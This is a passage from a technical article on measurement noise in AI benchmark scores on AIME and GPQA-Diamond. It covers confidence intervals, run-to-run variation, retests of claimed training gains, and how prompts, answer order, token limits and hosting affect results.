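| 198 | 95% | 1.5 points | ±3.0 | ±4.3 |

The last column applies when, for example, one model was scored on AIME 2025 and the other on AIME 2026. If both scores are near 90%, the gap must exceed 15 points, or between four and five problems, before the interval excludes zero. When both models answer the same questions, a paired comparison is usually more precise.

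Checking whether two models' intervals overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test. For two AIME scores near 90%, the intervals overlap until the scores are 21.5 points apart, but the interval for the gap excludes zero once the gap reaches 15.2 points. Large gains easily pass both tests. For example, the rise of more than 85 points from GPT-4o on AIME 2024 to GPT-5 on AIME 2025 is far more than the choice of problems could explain.

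Adding questions improves precision slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. GPQA-Diamond has 6.6 times as many questions as AIME but only 2.6 times the precision at the same score. Measuring a score of 95% to within one point either way would take about 1,800 questions.

Published standard errors may differ slightly from these. Miller's general formula divides by n − 1 when estimating the variance. The same adjustment explains why Inspect Evals reported a standard error of 7.9 points for GPT-5-nano's score of 23 out of 30, while the formula above gives 7.7.

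The formula also assumes that each question is a separate draw, but near-copies add much less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a school-mathematics test with many variants of each question template. Across repeated selections of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the selection had ten variants of each of ten templates. The enlarged AIME tests that Sun, Yu and colleagues made with BenchFill may have a milder version of this problem, since the added questions are rewrites of existing ones.

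### Where the usual interval breaks down

The ±1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Thirty results are too few for this approximation when nearly all of them are correct. A model that solves 27 of 30 problems gets an interval from 79.3% to 100.7%, though no model can score above 100%. A model that solves all 30 has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though thirty correct answers don't prove that it would never fail.

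The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method, avoids this by finding the success rates that are compatible with the result. A model with success rate p solves all 30 questions with probability p³⁰. That probability falls to 2.5% when p is 88.4%, so a perfect AIME score is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 88%.

The Wilson interval is an approximation that works well on small tests. It contains every success rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the score. A third option is a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior, an assumption about how likely each success rate was before the test. If the prior is that every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the distribution after the test is Beta(1 + correct answers, 1 + wrong answers), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

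| Method | 27 of 30 correct | 30 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 79.3% to 100.7% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 74.4% to 96.5% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 73.5% to 97.9% | 88.4% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 74.2% to 96.4% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

The three alternatives nearly agree. For 27 correct answers, they put the lower limit five or six points below that of the normal approximation. The choice of method matters much less on GPQA-Diamond, where 188 correct answers out of 198 give a normal interval of 91.9% to 98.0% and a Wilson interval of 91.0% to 97.2%.

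Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated benchmarks, where they knew the true success rate. They picked 100 success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results for tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also fell short. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level at every size, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

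Those figures average over success rates from 0 to 1, and the normal approximation does worse near the top of the scale, where leading models now score. A model with a true success rate of 95% solves all 30 problems in 21% of tests, and each time the normal interval has zero width at 100% and misses the true rate. Overall, the 95% normal interval contains the true rate only 78% of the time, compared with 94% for the Wilson interval.

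The failures also occur with real results. When Bowyer and colleagues calculated error bars for models' first attempts at the 15 problems of AIME II 2025, some of the normal intervals extended past 100% and others had zero width.

When two models were tested on separate small sets of questions, the normal interval also contained the true gap between them much less often than it should. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution, a standard correction for small samples, made the intervals contain the true gap more often, but on the smallest tests they were more than 100 points wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Bayesian method here, partly because it also gives the probability that one model is better than the other. If one model solves 27 of 30 problems and another solves all 30 of a separate set, there is a 94% probability that the second model is better.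 If they solve 28 and 29, a gap of 3.3 points, the probability is only 69%. Both figures assume that the two sets of problems came from the same population.

Bayesian intervals depend on the prior, and a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, 5% as much as 95%, is unrealistic for a leading model. Bowyer and colleagues tested this prior on true rates that cluster, for example around 83%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but the problem faded quickly as the number of questions grew. They grant that the normal approximation works on benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they set no exact size at which it becomes safe. They argue that evaluators don't need to find that size, because the alternatives are just as easy to use and do no worse on large tests.

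Another approach draws on other models' results. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, fitted a generalized linear mixed model, which, like item response theory, estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. For 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, it gave similar estimates of accuracy on the wider population of questions, with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on further assumptions, such as how question difficulties are distributed.

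### Problems that are out of reach

A long tail of difficulty makes the choice of questions more important. Suppose that one problem in fifteen is out of reach of a model and that the model always solves the rest. Its average score over the whole population is 93.3%. A random set of 30 problems contains two impossible ones on average, but the number varies a good deal:

- The set contains none with probability (14/15)³⁰, or about 13%, and the model scores 100%.
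- It contains four or more with a probability of about 14%, and the model scores 86.7% or less.

The attainable score therefore differs by more than 13 points between a lucky set of questions and an unlucky one. Its standard deviation is 4.6 points, exactly what the standard error formula gives for a success rate of 93.3%. The long tail doesn't increase the total noise in a single run, but it does determine how much of that noise comes from the choice of questions. If the model had a 93.3% chance of solving each problem, repeated runs could average the noise away. With the long tail, the model gets the same result on every run, so all of the noise comes from the choice of questions.

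Most tests fall between these extremes. The invented test in the previous section had 24 questions with a 99% success rate, four with 50% and two with 1%. If its questions are a random sample, the standard error of a single run is about 6.3 points, and averaging more runs can reduce it to no lower than about 5.1 points.

The random choice of questions can also hide a real improvement. Suppose a successor solves half of the problems its predecessor could never solve, which raises its population average by 3.3 points. A random set of 30 problems has a 36% chance of containing none of the newly solvable ones. On such a set, the two models would have identical scores no matter how many times they were run. For a random set of 198 questions, the chance is about 0.1%.

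The AIME committee orders each paper roughly by difficulty and includes a few very hard problems every time, so the papers are not random sets of problems. Suppose that only the last two problems on each of the two papers can be out of reach, and that each of these four has a 50% chance of being out of reach. The average number out of reach is still two in thirty, but the chance that none are falls from 13% to 6%, the chance that four or more are falls from 14% to 6%, and the standard deviation falls from 4.6 points to 3.3. If only the last problem on each paper were ever out of reach, and it always was, the attainable score would be the same every year.

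Qiu's results on MATH-500, whose problems are labeled by subject and difficulty, support the idea that a fixed mix reduces noise. Scores varied 2.9 times as much when the mix of labels changed between selections of problems as when it stayed the same. With a fixed mix, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right score 99% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. A fixed mix probably helps less on AIME than this comparison suggests, because Qiu's changing selections took whole groups of problems with the same labels, which made the mix vary more than it would in a simple random sample.

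The benefit also depends on whether problems that are hard for people are hard for models. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers assigned and how hard the questions were for 22 models. If AIME's ordering were an equally poor guide, the number of problems too hard for a model would vary almost as much as in a random set. AIME's ordering seems to be a better guide, since GPT-5's failures on the 2025 problems were concentrated in the last two positions on each paper.

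### Differences between AIME years

One model's scores on different years' exams show how much the choice of problems matters. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) reports AIME scores for a Qwen3.5 model with thinking mode off, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The model scored 60.0% on the 2022 exam, 57.3% on 2023, 67.9% on 2024 and 52.5% on 2025. The best and worst years are 15.4 points apart, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 6.5 points.

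Random sets of 30 problems would produce a standard deviation of about 9.0 points if the model either always or never solved each problem, and about 5.6 points if its success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The observed 6.5 falls between the two, so there is no clear sign that AIME's design makes its years more alike than random sets would be. But four years are too few to rule this out, because under the usual assumptions the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 4 to 24 points.

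*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for 12 models. None scored higher on the 2025 problems, and the average drop was 7.2 points. The table shows five of these models, including a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 79.5% | 65.8% | −13.7 |
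| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 70.4% | −8.3 |
| o1 | 74.6% | 71.4% | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 69.3% | 51.5% | −17.8 |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 54.8% | −8.8 |

Based on these figures, a new model would have needed to be about seven points better than its predecessor to score the same on AIME 2025 as the predecessor did on AIME 2024.

The gaps between models also changed. QwQ led o1 by 4.9 points on the 2024 problems and trailed it by 5.6 points on the 2025 ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B likewise went from 5.7 points ahead of o1-mini to 3.3 behind. Random variation in the models' answers may explain part of these reversals, and some models may also have seen the 2024 problems in training. Either way, a lead of about five points on one year's AIME was not enough to predict which model would lead on the next.

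Some score differences between years are too large to be explained by chance. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model not specially trained for long reasoning, on 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and on the 30 problems from 2025. Averaged over five runs, it scored 40% on the older problems and 1% on the new ones, or one or two correct answers in 150 attempts. For a model with a true success rate of 40%, the standard error on 30 questions is 8.9 points, so the 39-point drop is more than four standard errors. Either the 2025 problems were much harder for this model than the typical older problem, or it had learned from the older ones in training.

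## Why the same model scores differently from run to run

A model that takes the same 30 AIME problems twice will often get two different scores because it gives different answers to the same question on different runs. This variation is answer-sampling noise. Unlike question-sampling noise, it shrinks when evaluators repeat the test and average the scores.

### Why the answers change

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to e^(z/T). If the top token scores one unit more than the next, it is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at a temperature of 1 and about 150 times as likely at a temperature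 of 0.2. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different word early in a long chain of working can lead to a different method and a different final answer.

Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token, it often writes different text from run to run. This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

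The order of the additions inside a model depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. Batch size varies with other users' traffic, so two identical requests can produce slightly different token scores. *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes one company's test, in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. When the company changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts were identical. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes from earlier studies that the variation can affect the final answer as well as the wording.

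Rounding matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two temperature-zero runs that diverge at such a point. The model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in the other. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding hardly changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly changes those between 0.2 and 0.8. Over thousands of tokens the effect can be large. When Yuan and colleagues varied only the batch size and the hardware, one small reasoning model's temperature-zero scores on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9 points.

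Temperature zero can also raise or lower the score. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an older small model, on reasoning puzzles. It scored 24.8% at temperature zero and 29.0% when they averaged 50 attempts per question at a temperature of 0.7. On an instruction-following test, it scored higher at temperature zero, with 74.5% against 71.1%. Many reasoning models don't let the user choose a temperature.

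Some luck would remain even if a model's answers were perfectly repeatable. If a model solves a question half the time at its normal temperature, fixing its choices means it will always solve that question or always fail it, and more runs can't average this out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, saw this trade-off when comparing models on a coding test. Noise from sampling answers was larger than noise from sampling questions at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same.

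### Separating the two kinds of noise

Wang separates them with the law of total variance. Let pᵢ be the model's success rate on question i, and p̄ the average of these rates. The variance of a single answer to a randomly chosen question is p̄(1 − p̄), and it splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part measures how much the success rates differ between questions, and it produces question-sampling noise. The second measures how much the answers to one question vary, and it produces answer-sampling noise. For a test with n questions and k attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

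Var(avg@k) = (average of (pᵢ − p̄)²) / n + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (n × k)

Only the second term contains k, so averaging over more runs shrinks only the answer-sampling noise. More questions shrink both.

The answer-sampling term follows from the same reasoning as the standard error of a score. One attempt at question i has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and because the attempts are independent, the variance of the number of correct answers is the sum of these variances. Dividing the number correct by n gives the score, so the standard error from answer sampling alone is

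SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁) + ... + pₙ(1 − pₙ)) / n

In the thirty-question example, the model's chance of answering correctly, p, is 99% on 24 questions, 50% on four and 1% on two. The variances p(1 − p) sum to 1.26, and the four questions at 50% account for about 80% of that total. The standard error of a single run's score is therefore √1.26 / 30, or 3.7 percentage points. For avg@k, the average score over k runs, the standard error is divided by √k.

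| Runs averaged | Answer-sampling noise | Question-sampling noise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 points | 5.1 points | 6.3 points |
| 4 | 1.9 points | 5.1 points | 5.5 points |
| 8 | 1.3 points | 5.1 points | 5.3 points |
| 32 | 0.7 points | 5.1 points | 5.2 points |

The combined figure is less than the sum of the other two because variances add and standard errors do not. An evaluator who wants to know how well the model does on only these thirty questions needs just the answer-sampling column, and 32 runs make that estimate more than five times as precise as a single run does. Going from eight runs to 32 barely improves the precision of a claim about questions of this kind in general.

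Some researchers mix up these two aims when they publish error bars. Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, a test of fewer than 100 tasks for AI agents, for basing their confidence intervals only on the variation between runs. Such an interval is too narrow if readers take the score as a measure of general ability.

Running a test only a few times and taking the standard deviation of the scores gives an unreliable estimate of answer-sampling noise. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of being answered correctly. Estimates of the noise variance based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the results for each question.

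An evaluator with question-level results can estimate the standard error from answer sampling. If p is the observed success rate on a question, k the number of runs and n the number of questions, the evaluator adds up p(1 − p) over all questions, divides by k − 1, takes the square root and divides by n. Suppose a model solves 26 AIME problems in all four of its runs, solves three problems in three of the four, and never solves the last. Its avg@4 is 94.2%. The sum is 3 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.56, and the standard error is √(0.56 / 3) / 30, or 1.4 points. The formula needs at least two runs, because an evaluator can't tell from one answer per question how often the model would have answered differently.

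### What thirty questions are worth

The questions that make a score unstable also make it sensitive to ability. Under the one-parameter formula, for a fixed number of questions, how fast the score rises with ability and its answer-sampling variance are both proportional to the average of p(1 − p). In the thirty-question example, the score rises at a rate of 4.2 points per unit of ability, and the answer-sampling noise in one run is 3.7 points. A single run therefore measures the model's ability with a standard error of 3.7 / 4.2, or about 0.9 units.

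On a test of m questions that the model solves half the time, the score rises by 25 points per unit of ability and the noise is 50 / √m points. The standard error in ability is the ratio, 2 / √m. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives m ≈ 5, so the thirty questions carry about as much information about the model's ability as five questions at 50%. In general, the equivalent number is

m = 4 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + ... + pₙ(1 − pₙ))

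The much weaker model solves each of the 24 easiest questions half the time and almost never solves the rest, so only about 24 questions help measure its ability. Its score varies more between runs, with a standard error of 8.2 points, but it also changes by about 20 points for each unit of ability. A small spread between runs can therefore be misleading. The stronger model's score looks more stable partly because few of the questions can still measure differences in its ability.

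Running the stronger model 32 times multiplies the information by 32 and cuts the standard error in ability to about 0.16 units. That precision depends on the one-parameter formula, which assumes that ability determines success on every question. But a model may happen to know a technique that solves two of the four informative questions. Thirty-two runs would then measure its performance on those four very accurately, but we would still know little about its performance on other questions of similar difficulty.

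The calculation also assumes that the model can't get questions right by guessing, which is nearly true on AIME but not on GPQA-Diamond. If a model guesses blindly on ten of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, those guesses add about 0.7 percentage points of noise to a single run and carry no information about its ability.

### Measured spreads

An evaluator can estimate answer-sampling noise from a published score alone by assuming a distribution of success rates across questions. Wang found that the Beta(p̄, 1 − p̄) distribution, which puts many questions near 0% or 100% and fewer in the middle, fits the success rates on several benchmarks well. Under this distribution, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is p̄(1 − p̄) / 2, so half the total variance comes from the answers and half from the questions. The estimated answer-sampling noise is √(p̄(1 − p̄) / (2nk)).

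Measurements from several groups can be used to check this rule. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on AIME 2024. They ran each model with 20 random seeds, the numbers that start the random draws, so each seed gave a separate run. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across their tests. If the answers to AIME's 30 questions are independent, the standard deviation of the score is at most √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure can't be a standard deviation on AIME. It is probably the gap between the lowest and highest scores, because their later results for the same nine models, with ten seeds, give standard deviations of 3.2 to 7.7 points.

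The Microsoft team that developed the Phi-4-reasoning models ran several larger models 50 times each on AIME 2025. Scores ranged from 30% to 70% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B and from 70% to 100% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The team took these ranges from smoothed curves, which may exaggerate the extremes. It reports standard deviations of 5.8 points for the DeepSeek model and 4.9 for o3-mini, so 50 runs would typically span about 26 and 22 points. That is still a difference of several problems between a model's best and worst runs.

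Two groups measured how much scores still vary after averaging. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model 128 times on each AIME 2024 problem and divided the attempts into 16 separate sets of eight. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) measured avg@32 with three seeds for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

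| Model and test | Score | Attempts averaged | Measured standard deviation | Estimate from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 28.7% | 1 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024 | 52.3% | 1 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, AIME 2025 | 51.5% | 1 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| o3-mini, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Xu and colleagues' model, AIME 2024 | 27.7% | 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
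| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 32 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 73.0% | 1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| o1, GPQA-Diamond | 76.7% | 1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The rule's estimates are within about a point of every measurement and are usually slightly too high. They are also consistent with *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), which reports standard deviations below 5 points on AIME and below 2 on GPQA across eight runs.

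Even averages over many attempts vary enough to affect small score gaps. The Microsoft team found that two averages of five runs by the same model could differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME 2025. Gkountouras and colleagues treat differences of a point or less as noise on a 30-problem test, but a model they trained scored 44.2% and 46.5% in two evaluations, each with 32 attempts per problem. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that another small Qwen model's pass@1 on AIME 2025 ranged from 20.4% to 23.3% over six evaluations.

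All these figures come from small models or from larger ones released by early 2025. Repeated runs of the leading 2026 models come from other benchmarks. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, ran each model three times in each condition. Standard deviations ranged from 0.19 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi K3. *GateTruth* (2026) ran three Anthropic models three times each on 60 hardware-design tasks and found standard deviations of 1.85 points for Opus, 2.53 for Sonnet and 0.73 for Haiku.

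Newer and stronger models still vary between runs, but three runs give only a rough idea of how much. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured value. *DecoyCount* therefore pools its results across models and conditions, which gives a standard deviation of 0.70 points, so it treats two single runs as different only if their scores are at least 1.93 points apart.

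These spreads don't apply to AIME or GPQA-Diamond, which have different numbers of questions and different success rates. For a model that scores 95%, the rule gives a standard deviation of 2.8 points for a single run on AIME and 1.1 on GPQA-Diamond. The difference between two such models' single-run scores on AIME would have a standard deviation of 4.0 points, so a one-problem gap would be very weak evidence that one model is better. Averaging 16 runs per model would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 1.0 points on AIME and 0.4 on GPQA-Diamond. The true figures may be lower, because Wang found that stronger models' success rates cluster even more closely around 0% and 100%.

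### Training gains that shrank when retested

Researchers who publish a new training method often support it with a higher AIME score. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that such AIME 2024 results use anywhere from one attempt per problem, for some models, to 64, for DeepSeek's. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, averages of 64 runs have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. A researcher who tries several versions of a method, runs each once and reports the best is likely to publish a lucky score.

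Hochlehnert and colleagues checked some of the published gains by retesting the models under uniform conditions, with ten seeds on each AIME test. Nine of the models were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B that their developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table leaves out two of these, L1-Exact and L1-Max, because their training prioritized shorter answers over accuracy.

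| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain | AIME 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | | 22.3% | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | +0.2 | 21.3% | −1.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | +2.6 | 22.7% | +0.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | +1.0 | 24.7% | +2.4 |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | +3.3 | 24.0% | +1.7 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 34.7% | +6.0 | 24.0% | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | +7.6 | 27.0% | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | +8.3 | 30.3% | +8.0 |

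The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other mathematics tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement when they retested the models. They conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust gains across benchmarks.

They may judge some of the others too harshly. They point out that the improvements on AIME 2024 lie entirely within the range over which the starting model's own scores vary. But the scores in the table are averages of ten runs, which vary much less than single runs do. Based on the standard deviations they report, answer-sampling noise gives each gain in the table a standard error of two to three points. STILL-3-1.5B's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 and FastCuRL's of 7.6 are therefore unlikely to come from lucky answers alone. These gains may still fail to generalise, and STILL-3-1.5B's shrank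 to 1.7 points on the 2025 problems.

Larger gains held up better. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025. The general-purpose Qwen model it started from scored 12.3% and 7.3%. Both gains exceed 18 points, far more than the noise.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten seeds for tests as small as AIME and publishing the standard deviation along with the average. Averaging ten runs reduces a standard deviation of 6 points to 1.9, which is small enough to detect a gain like DeepScaleR's on those problems but not a gain of two or three points.

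### Pass@k and majority voting

Pass@k and majority-vote scores are not comparable with pass@1 scores, and the gap between two models can change completely from one measure to another. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of solving each question and the other with a 90% chance. Their pass@1 scores differ by 30 points. If each model's most common answer from many attempts is scored instead, both get 100%.

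Pass@k can rank two models in the opposite order from pass@1. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each question on any attempt, while another always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. The second model leads by 50% to 10% in pass@1 but trails by 50% to 97% in pass@32. The first model's advantage in pass@32 is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt, as a proof checker can in formal mathematics.

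Real models can also improve on one metric while barely changing or falling on another. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR led its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points in pass@1 but only 0.2 points in pass@10. Training seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve many new ones. When Gkountouras and colleagues trained a small Qwen model, its avg@32 on AIME 2025 rose from 26.2% to 28.1%, but its majority-vote score fell from 43.3% to 36.7%. They treat this two-problem drop as too noisy to interpret.

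Pass@k can also be much noisier than avg@k when both use the same attempts. Across Xu and colleagues' 16 sets of eight attempts, the standard deviation was 2.0 points for avg@8 and 5.5 for pass@8. Avg@8 uses all eight results for each problem, while pass@8 depends only on whether at least one was correct, so a single lucky attempt can raise pass@8 by 3.3 points.

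## Test conditions and leaked questions

Averaging over more runs removes noise, but it can't correct for the conditions of the test. If a poor prompt lowers a model's success rates by three points on average, the average of a thousand runs will still be three points too low. This is a systematic difference, or bias. For two models A and B,

measured gap = true gap + (bias of B − bias of A) + noise

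The true gap here is the one under the conditions the reader cares about. Evaluators try to test models in the same way because the biases cancel if the conditions affect both models equally. But identical conditions can affect models differently. For example, a limit of 8,000 tokens has no effect on a model that answers in 3,000 tokens but cuts off one that needs 20,000.

### Prompts and answer options

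Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, measured several such biases using four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged 64 attempts per question, so little noise remained. When they repeated the test under the same conditions, ten of the twelve averages moved by less than half a point, and the largest change was 1.4 points. They then changed one condition at a time.

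| Condition changed | Benchmark | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction placed before the problem instead of after it | AIME | Under 2 points |
| Number of processors sharing the model | AIME and GPQA-Diamond | Under 2 points |
| Version of the problem file | AIME | Up to 3.9 points |
| Order of the options or position of the correct answer | GPQA-Diamond | Mostly above 5 points |

Some AIME files describe every diagram in drawing code, and others leave diagrams out. The models usually scored higher with the full descriptions.

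GPQA-Diamond has no fixed order of options, but some evaluation programs always put the correct answer first. The models scored highest under that arrangement. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to 20 of the 198 questions and picks the first option each time. It gets about five right if the options are shuffled and all 20 if the correct answer always comes first, a difference of 7.6 percentage points.

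When the correct answer was always listed first, the four models scored 2.2 to 6.5 points above DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond figures. On AIME 2024, which has no answer options, they came within 2.3 points of DeepSeek's figures, so the position of the correct answer probably explains much of the gap on GPQA-Diamond. The paper's experiments show that such choices can raise a score, but not that developers make them for that reason, although its subtitle uses the phrase "strategic overclaiming".

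The wording of the prompt seems to matter less for recent models. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond. Each used a different prompt, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single program varied about as much. But with only 198 questions, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect of two or three points.

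Leaving out the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, can have a larger effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that this consistently lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions.

### Temperature, software and hardware

Hochlehnert and colleagues also varied the technical settings on AIME 2024. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved some models' average scores by up to 15 points, and scores were generally better at higher temperatures. Changing top_p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, moved average scores by up to 8 points. When the same models were run on five computing clusters, scores differed by up to 8 points for one small model and 6 for another.

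Noise probably accounts for part of these ranges. Averages of ten runs still vary by a couple of points, so chance alone would typically produce a range of about 4 points across five averages, and about 6 points across the 11 averages in the temperature test. The temperature effect is too large to be explained by chance alone, but the hardware effect may be much smaller than 8 points. Sun, Lin and colleagues found differences below 2 points with 64 attempts, although they changed only the number of processors, not the type.

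The effect of evaluation software on scores is similarly uncertain. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried two programs. One model scored 26.6% with both, while another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. These are averages of only three runs, so the 4.5-point difference is less than two standard errors.

### Reasoning effort and tools

Many reasoning models let the user choose how much effort the model puts into an answer. This setting can affect scores more than a new model generation does, as in the AIME 2025 results that Balunovic and colleagues measured for two successive OpenAI models.

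| Reasoning effort | o3-mini | o4-mini | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48.3% | 61.7% | 13.3 points |
| Medium | 76.7% | 84.2% | 7.5 points |
| High | 86.7% | 91.7% | 5.0 points |

Going from low to high effort added 38 points for o3-mini and 30 for the newer o4-mini. A reader who compared o3-mini at high effort with o4-mini at medium effort would conclude that the older model was better. Even at matching settings, the gap between them ranges from 5 to 13 points, partly because both models have less room to improve at high effort.

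Tools change what a test measures. A model that can run code can check thousands of cases by brute force, which makes some AIME problems much easier. Web access is even riskier for a public benchmark. Epoch AI warns that a model may find the original dataset or a site that has copied its questions. The software that gives a model its tools also affects scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming tasks, switching this software changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points.

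### Answers lost to token limits

A model that reasons correctly can still be marked wrong if a token limit stops it before it states its choice. In *The Metanym Game*, Nordfors (2026) ran 12 models on GPQA-Diamond with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82 of 198 questions right (41.4%), but the marking program couldn't read 103 of its answers. When Nordfors asked it those 103 questions again with a limit of 8,192 tokens, its score rose to 80.8%.

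On the first attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have ranked last of the 12 models, below GPT-4o-mini, but after the correction it ranked first. The corrected score may still be too low, because it counts 13 remaining unreadable answers as wrong. Marking rules also affected the model's score, which fell from 80.8% to 77.3% when Nordfors accepted only answers with an explicit final statement.

Hosting companies can cause similar losses even when the evaluator doesn't set a low token limit. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies and found that the choice of host affected GPQA-Diamond scores more than any other factor it examined. Some hosts cut answers short or enforced lower token limits than they advertised. Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

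Epoch AI normally reruns failed requests, but in this experiment it counted them as wrong answers, which exaggerates the effect. It also found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so a test soon after release can make a new generation look weaker than it is.

### Developers' scores and independent scores

Despite all these ways to go wrong, developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores agree fairly well with independent ones. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own. For each model it calculated

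z = (published score − Epoch AI's score) / Epoch AI's standard error

A value of z beyond 1.96 in either direction would count as a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | 0.55 |
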